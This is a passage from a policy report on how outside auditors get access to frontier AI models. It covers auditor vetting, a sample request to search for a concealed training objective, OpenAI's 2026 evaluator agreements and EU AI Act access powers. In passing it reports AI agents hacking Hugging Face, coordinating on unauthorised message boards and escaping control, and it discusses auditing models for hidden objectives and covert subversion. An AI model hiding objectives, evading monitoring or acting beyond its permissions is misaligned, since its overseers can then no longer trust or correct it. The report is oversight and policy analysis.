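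A ban on simultaneous work also protects less than it seems to, because someone who finishes at one lab on Friday could start at its rival on Monday and remember just as much. A three-month wait after each four-month audit would reduce this risk, but each evaluator could then be embedded for at most four months in every seven. The public would also lose comparisons, since someone who has seen how two labs monitor their models is well placed to say which does it badly. I would apply the ban only to individuals who have seen specific trade secrets, and list those secrets in the approval.

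### Who does the vetting

At present the developer usually vets its own auditors. It knows its systems and can move quickly, but it can pick people it expects to be lenient. An auditor who works with five developers may have to go through five sets of checks.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered only if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law, so a search for a model's hidden objective could fall outside the registry if no state law requires such a search.

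Registration lists auditors more than it tests their competence. Auditors submit their certifications, the standards they use and a description of up to 500 words, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct and can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

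The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or take on an audit if they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. Accenture's sales partnership would be a good test of that wording. Nobody may work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit can't look for a job at the company during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules. The act sets no requirements for cybersecurity or staff screening.

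A companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to real vetting. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise as "independent verification organizations". It must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The auditors may charge market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a designation. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and the act states that developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Engineers from competing AI companies will join safety experts on the working groups that advise on the criteria, so the companies will have some say in who is qualified to assess them.

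Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee it. This would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed American companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Every developer could then rely on a single vetting of each auditor, much as the EU sets common criteria for researchers who want data from large online platforms. However, the field is so small that the examiners would often know the auditors they were vetting.

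An approver could use accreditation to judge whether a team is generally fit to do audits, but would still need the access request to judge whether that team needs a particular company's training data.

### What the request should contain

A request should start with a question that the audit could answer, such as "Did training give this model an objective that it conceals?" A question this specific lets the approver tell which assets are relevant and lets the auditor explain, for each asset, why something less sensitive wouldn't be enough. "Is the model safe?" is too broad to show which assets are relevant.

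The request should also state how much confidence the answer will deserve. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. (These levels measure confidence in the findings, unlike Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which measure access.)

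The people, dates and test conditions need the same precision. An approval for "the audit team" lets the auditor add members later, and "four weeks" may include the week the developer spends setting up accounts. Test conditions include which version of the model the auditor gets and whether filters are on.

Destroying copies can conflict with keeping evidence. AB 1405 will require auditors to keep the documents that support a covered audit's results for at least ten years. Deleting everything would break that rule, and nobody could check the findings afterwards. The request should list what the auditor will delete and what they will keep.

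### A sample request

In this example, a hypothetical audit team wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective. Post-training is the later stage of training, when the developer uses example conversations and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

> **Question.** Did post-training give the model an objective that it conceals from users and from the developer's own tests? **Assets.** The team requests (1) chat and plain-text queries to two checkpoints: A, the last before post-training, and B, the version planned for release; (2) read access to activations from up to four layers of each checkpoint, through an interface on the developer's servers; and (3) a search tool for the post-training data, including example conversations, grading instructions and rewards, with personal information masked. It does not request gradients, the ability to change the model or a copy of the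 weights. **Why less access is not enough.** The model may have learned not to reveal the objective in conversation. The training data may show that the developer accidentally rewarded the objective, and a summary could omit those examples. Comparing activations in A and B on the same text may show whether a suspicious pattern arose during post-training. The team will use only queries and data search for the first ten days. It will then read activations only to test a suspected objective it has described in writing. **People.** J. Moreau (lead), K. Lindqvist and S. Adeyemi (activations), R. Walsh (data search). Walsh worked in the developer's billing department until 14 months ago. None of the four will work at another AI developer during the audit. **Duration.** The audit lasts 30 business days, starting when all four people can use both checkpoints and the search tool. The accounts then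 close automatically. The developer adds back any day lost to an outage. **Test conditions.** The developer keeps both checkpoints unchanged, switches off output filters and shows B's full chain of thought. It does not share the team's prompts with the staff who train the model. The team runs the same tests for several made-up objectives to measure how often its methods raise false alarms. **Outputs.** The team will report an objective only if it predicts B's answers to 200 new prompts better than the made-up objectives do. If the team finds none, it will describe what it searched and will not claim that none exists. It may export up to 100 megabytes of statistics and short excerpts after a security check. The developer has five business days to mark trade secrets in the draft, and the report will explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. **Destruction of copies.** Raw activations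 and full training documents stay on the developer's servers. The developer deletes the team's stored activations 60 days after publication unless someone disputes a finding. The team keeps its prompts, code, statistics and approved excerpts in encrypted storage for ten years.

The export limit makes it much harder to take a copy of the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,400 times the limit. The limit also restricts how many activations someone can export. If a layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), also at two bytes each, a 1,000-token prompt generates about 16 megabytes of activations in that layer, so only about six such prompts would fit within the limit. The limit wouldn't stop anyone from memorising a trade secret or photographing a screen, which is one reason to name and vet the people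 who will have access.

The audit also relies on a search tool that the developer built. If the developer left documents out of it, the team might never know, so even a flawless report couldn't rule out deception.

The request for activations is the easiest part to challenge. The tools that read activations gave little help to the AI investigator in AuditBench, and the three teams that found the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game had the weights as well as the training data. An approver could reasonably grant the queries and data search and tell the team to apply again if it needs activations. But a second decision that took ten business days would use up a third of the audit. The approver could avoid that delay by approving both stages at the start and keeping the activations interface locked until the team files its written description of the suspected objective.

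## Approval by the developer alone

The hypothetical team would have to send this request to the developer, because in autumn 2026 no law required frontier companies to give outside evaluators access. The developer decides whether to answer, how much access to grant and often how much of the audit to make public.

### From invitation to publication

The developer usually starts the process by inviting outsiders to take part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three jobs it offers them. Some run their own tests for dangerous abilities, some review OpenAI's testing methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on problems from their field and score how much it helps.

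The work that outside assessors are given affects how far they can contradict the company. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed this work but didn't repeat it, because OpenAI thought few organisations had the computing infrastructure and expertise to do so. Their criticism led OpenAI to change the method, but they had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

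Assessors then sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI has published excerpts from these contracts. In one, anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model is confidential unless the model is public by the time the assessor wants to publish. If OpenAI never releases the model, the findings could stay secret until it agrees otherwise. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a clause like this could keep the most alarming findings from the public. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by it couldn't tell readers what limits on its access it had accepted.

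OpenAI and the assessor then agree on the assessment's questions, models and dates before access begins. By default, OpenAI provides models it intends to release, and it gives deeper access when it considers this necessary. With GPT-5, for example, it gave some assessors early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards or access to the chain of thought.

The developer reads the assessor's draft before publication. In 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. The findings may then appear in the assessor's own report, as a summary in the developer's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), or both.

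For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases, so evaluators would not have to rush before a launch.

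### Why the developer might be the right approver

The developer owns the assets and is the first to suffer if they leak. It also knows where its records are and what they contain, so it can often find a safer way to answer an auditor's question than an outside approver could.

A developer that approves access alone can also act immediately. OpenAI agreed on terms for the Hugging Face investigation on July 29, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work at OpenAI that evening.

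OpenAI then removed obstacles that an outside approver, such as a judge, probably wouldn't have known about, even if they had approved the investigation the same day. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help them read the transcripts, but its filters against hacking interfered, so OpenAI turned them off for the investigators. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and later 400 million.

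The developer doesn't bear all the costs of its decision. Suppose a leak and a missed flaw would each do $10 million of harm. By the earlier formula, V / (V + H), the approver should grant a request if the chance of a leak is below 50%. But suppose the developer would bear the full cost of the leak and only $2 million of the cost of the flaw, while users and strangers would bear the rest. Its own cut-off would be 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. It would refuse a request with a 30% chance of a leak, even though granting it would be better overall.

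An audit that the company expects to be embarrassing may do the company more harm than good, even if it poses no security risk. In that case, no security measure will make the company want to approve the request.

The same problem can also lead a developer to grant auditors too much access. Criminals could use stolen weights to attack people who have never dealt with the company, so a developer that considers only its own losses may protect the weights too little.

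### Three OpenAI engagements in 2026

OpenAI gave evaluators access under several sets of terms in 2026. The table compares three of them. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation come from Wijk and colleagues, and those of the summer pilot come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The main sources for the November agreements are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds the rules on devices and record-keeping.

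| Term | Hugging Face investigation | Summer pilot | November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from Apollo, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Six days over three visits, July 29 to August 16 | July 21 to August 11 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about June 26 to July 13 | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | A separate topic for each organisation |
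| Evidence | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, with no queries to the main model involved | Internal code and documents | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records |
| Staff | Nine researchers spoke to the investigators in depth | Some technical staff | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI approves |
| Supervision | Work on OpenAI's premises | Escorts, and OpenAI devices that never left the premises | Apollo: OpenAI devices and a record of formal conversations |
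| Reports | Private reports to OpenAI and a detailed public one | A 61-page private report and a broad public summary | Apollo: two public reports. Goodfire: work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators could say whether anything important was missing | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose this | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

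The investigation and the pilot overlapped and involved the same two nonprofits, but they had different redaction rules. OpenAI may have had a security reason for the difference, since even a note about what is missing from a report on a monitoring system could help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. They also said they had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported making after the pilot.

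In the Hugging Face investigation, six of the seven questions closely matched ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a reasonable question, but it could also shift some blame from the model to the test. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose during training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

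OpenAI also chose the dates. It ended the period on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the transcripts supported that explanation. But agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covered what happened before and after the attack. The investigators didn't see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

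The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for data. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it gave them a fuller set of 1,196, including some they already had. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate, then looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

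Other auditors who depend on a company for data could use this method, because records from two separate systems should agree. It catches careless omissions better than deliberate ones, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

OpenAI said the investigators couldn't query the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. That makes the restriction look less like an attempt to hide evidence from outsiders. An independent approver could still have asked whether the investigators might run the model safely on an isolated machine.

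### Four agreements in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- **Apollo Research** will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by models against their developers' intentions. The claims are that training didn't encourage it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.
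- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions.
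- **Goodfire** will study the internals of models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug them. This is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, and the reasoning and rewards from training runs. Its access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo can suggest interviewees, subject to OpenAI's approval.

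If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason, because readers will learn that it refused. The arrangement is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpt that made even the contract's terms confidential. Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

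### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short of that level of access.

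Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, which she thinks matters because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. If Apollo's team hears from someone OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

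Another complaint, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. It also reports that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluation team.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

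"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since employees don't all have the same access. METR's more precise proposal in October was that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An employee investigating whether models misbehave during internal use could presumably message colleagues without having each name added to a list. By that standard, the critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The lack of industry standards may explain a cautious first pilot, but standards were no better in September, when Altman made the promise.

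In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

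Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo's assessment has two stages, so without that detail it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the agreement or just started with the narrowest part of it. The missing access would still affect the result, because records of one training run could help Apollo judge whether that training encouraged subversion but couldn't establish that OpenAI's models had never attempted it during internal use. Nightingale predicts in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

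An itemised request and a written answer to each item would have made this dispute much easier to judge.

### Anthropic's pledge and control over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8.

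Anthropic disputed that this accurately described all of its discussions. It told Reuters that it keeps a right of approval only over new firms' reports, while those firms learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. Anthropic therefore has more control over reports by new firms than over those by established ones. A sceptical reader would want the opposite, because a firm with no history at Anthropic has the least reason to be loyal to it.

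Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator despite the commercial ties of Faculty's owner, Accenture. At the time, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. Its answers to Reuters clarified the publication rules but not what evaluators could access. Faculty had worked with Anthropic before, so it should qualify for the freer terms. OpenAI's pilot has attracted more detailed criticism, partly because Apollo was able to publish more detailed terms.

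OpenAI's position has moved since 2025 from approving publications to redacting confidential information, but redaction can still remove important evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which could interest a rival but could also help explain why the model misbehaved. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases so readers could see where the original wording was missing.

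### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the break-in.

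Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

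In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denied firing the three for raising safety concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct also went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

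Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is true. OpenAI hasn't said what the three dismissed employees did, so they can't rebut the accusation. The dismissals could affect audits either way, because employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less, especially if the line between helpful context and confidential information is unclear.

OpenAI's list of approved interviewees might help with this if it also includes the topics they may discuss, because they could then point to written permission. It doesn't help employees who have noticed a problem but aren't on the list, and an auditor may most need to hear from them.

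The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and METR was one of the four organisations it signed with in November.

### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it did not specify how to conduct the evaluations.

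That leaves approval with the developer. A company can choose an evaluator, negotiate a narrow scope and redact the report, and still claim that the evaluation was independent. OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. thezvi finds this plausible, even though he thinks the same agreements break Altman's promise. The agreements could do both because the accord commits companies to much less than Altman promised.

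An evaluator whose request is refused can complain publicly that the company isn't honouring the accord. This may have some effect on companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House, but the evaluator still has no one to appeal to who can overrule the refusal.

Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, a California law that defines reportable incidents narrowly. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access voluntarily and could have refused.

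### Accountability, speed and misuse

Accountability is the weakest part of this design. The developer doesn't have to give reasons for refusing a request, and the auditor has nobody to appeal to. Most of the pressure on the company comes from publicity, which works only if the auditor is free to disclose what it was refused. Apollo's terms allow this, but an auditor bound by the terms in the 2025 excerpts might have had to keep quiet.

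Developers could be more open about their access decisions without giving up control of them. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. It could also record which requests for access it granted and explain why it refused the rest. Lawsuits can also hold a company responsible for harm, but a lawsuit over an incident comes too late to get an auditor access beforehand. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

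The speed of approval has varied. The Hugging Face investigators started on the day the two sides agreed on terms, but they didn't get the fuller set of transcripts until their third visit, in mid-August. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators 65 days after Altman's pledge and was still arguing with Apollo about access in December. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because a longer engagement needs more preparation. Still, a developer that wants an audit can approve access within hours, but nothing obliges it to act quickly.

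Approval by the developer alone protects fairly well against misuse by auditors. OpenAI can require escorts and company devices, set separate permissions for each dataset, and close an account as soon as something looks wrong. These measures also let the company see what the auditors are investigating, which is a drawback when they are investigating the company's own conduct.

It is harder to stop a developer from misusing its power to approve auditors. OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked easy evaluators in November, since even thezvi, who criticises the terms, calls all four good picks. The greater risk is that a company invites a tough, honest auditor but limits the audit's scope to exclude the most damaging evidence. The auditor's good reputation will then make the report look more complete than it is.

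## Approval by a government body alone

A developer can narrow an audit's scope unless someone has the power to overrule it. A law can give a public authority that power, allowing it to order access even when the company expects the findings to be embarrassing. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their weights. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers, has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

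The European Commission's online edition of the act sets out the process in Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on evaluations, and Article 101 on fines.

### Requests for information

The Commission starts by requesting information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

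The AI Office's first requests for information went out in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

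In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered about the summer's break-ins insufficient. On November 6, the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

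An authority can't order an audit of an incident it hasn't heard about. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so even an honest developer's reports may be incomplete.

The AI Office also asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models. NPR described outside evaluation as something the AI Act recommends, but Virkkunen called it an obligation for very capable models. Whichever is right, asking about outside testing is useful because a regulator may learn about limits on access that an evaluator's contract keeps confidential.

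OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information. The power to order access to a model was still untested.

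### Ordering access to a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the act, if the developer's answers to the office's questions were insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a risk that the model poses across the EU. A warning from the office's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt this second kind of evaluation. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the board's consent or a court's.

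The Commission can then request access to the model, stating its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. The access can cover:

- the model through an interface, and its source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's internal state, which evaluators may inspect and modify while the model runs.

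It can also include every level of access the developer's employees have. This is close to what Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators in September, except that the Commission could enforce it. Training data isn't on the list, though the list isn't exhaustive and Article 91 covers documents.

The access must suit the evaluation's objectives. If a lie-detection audit needs only one hidden layer, the developer would have a good argument against handing over the weights. But the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the work. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity in its order, which should prevent bottlenecks like the one the Hugging Face investigators faced until OpenAI raised their processing limit.

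The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This stops the developer from watching the evaluators and preparing its defence. But the developer also uses logs to notice when an intruder has taken over an evaluator's account, and the rule on logging doesn't assign anyone else to keep a record. It would be safer to send the logs to a separate security team that the developer can't question about the evaluators' work.

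Article 92 gives outside auditors no right to file a request, so the hypothetical team searching for a hidden objective would have to persuade the Commission to begin an evaluation and then to appoint the team. If the Commission did nothing, the team would have no refusal to appeal.

### Appointing the experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can draw up a standing list after an open call and pick from that list without another selection process, which would save time in an emergency. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement.

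Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's information security. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be an obvious problem, as would the agreements that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire signed with OpenAI in November 2026, which the Commission would have to consider until at least late 2027. The rule doesn't ban experts with such ties outright, which is sensible because so few organisations do this work.

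The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the act's criteria, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if their security lapses. The high standard of proof for objections stops a developer from delaying the evaluation by challenging one expert after another. However, a developer with a reasonable but unproven suspicion about an expert could be unable to keep that person away from its weights.

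### Fines and the courts

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The fine may not be enough on its own. If the company earned €1 billion a month from a model and expected the evaluation to force the model off the market, the largest possible fine would equal about 18 days of sales. But the Commission has stronger measures. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it can restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

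Fines take longer because the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count toward these limits.

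The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under general EU law, a company can also challenge the order for access itself, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the company wins after the evaluators have read its trade secrets, the evaluators will still know them. Requiring a court's approval before access, as with a search warrant, would reduce this problem.

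### Models not yet on the market

It is unclear whether the Commission could order access to a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that the act covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules won't be applied during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

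On the official's reading, an incident can bring an unreleased model under the law, but only after some of the harm has happened. An audit is often most useful before then. The hypothetical team wants to compare two checkpoints, neither of which would be on sale.

EU regulators may also be unable to act on older models for now. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

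### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest working example of a public body approving outsiders' requests. It lets researchers apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines. The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on each application. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

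Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can protect the data, that they need it for the time requested, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A university team could meet these conditions, but a consulting firm that sells services to the platforms probably couldn't.

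The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides whether to send the platform a request | 80 working days from the application |
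| The platform asks for changes | 15 days from receiving the request |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The platform provides access | A reasonable period, which the regulator sets in the request |

Eighty working days are 16 weeks, so a contested application that used all the time allowed would take just over 20 weeks before the platform had to start providing data, and mediation could add to this. Researchers studying how a platform has affected elections over several years might be able to wait that long, but an evaluator with two weeks' notice of a model's release couldn't.

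The procedure would suit periodic audits better, but two of its features would be worth copying even in a faster procedure. First, a company that refuses a request must propose an alternative, which makes it harder to refuse every request by claiming a trade secret. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to suggest a substitute when it refused to let the Hugging Face investigators query the main model. Second, the regulator approves the research but doesn't carry it out, so it has less reason to approve a weak project or defend its findings.

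However, platform data is less dangerous than model weights. A data leak could expose millions of people's private information, but it wouldn't give a criminal a working copy of the platform. A regulator used to judging privacy safeguards would need different expertise to decide whether an auditor can safely fine-tune a model.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, but they can't compel developers to provide them, so they rely on companies' cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. In both countries, the developer still decides whether to approve access, and it can refuse or offer less than the government auditor wants.

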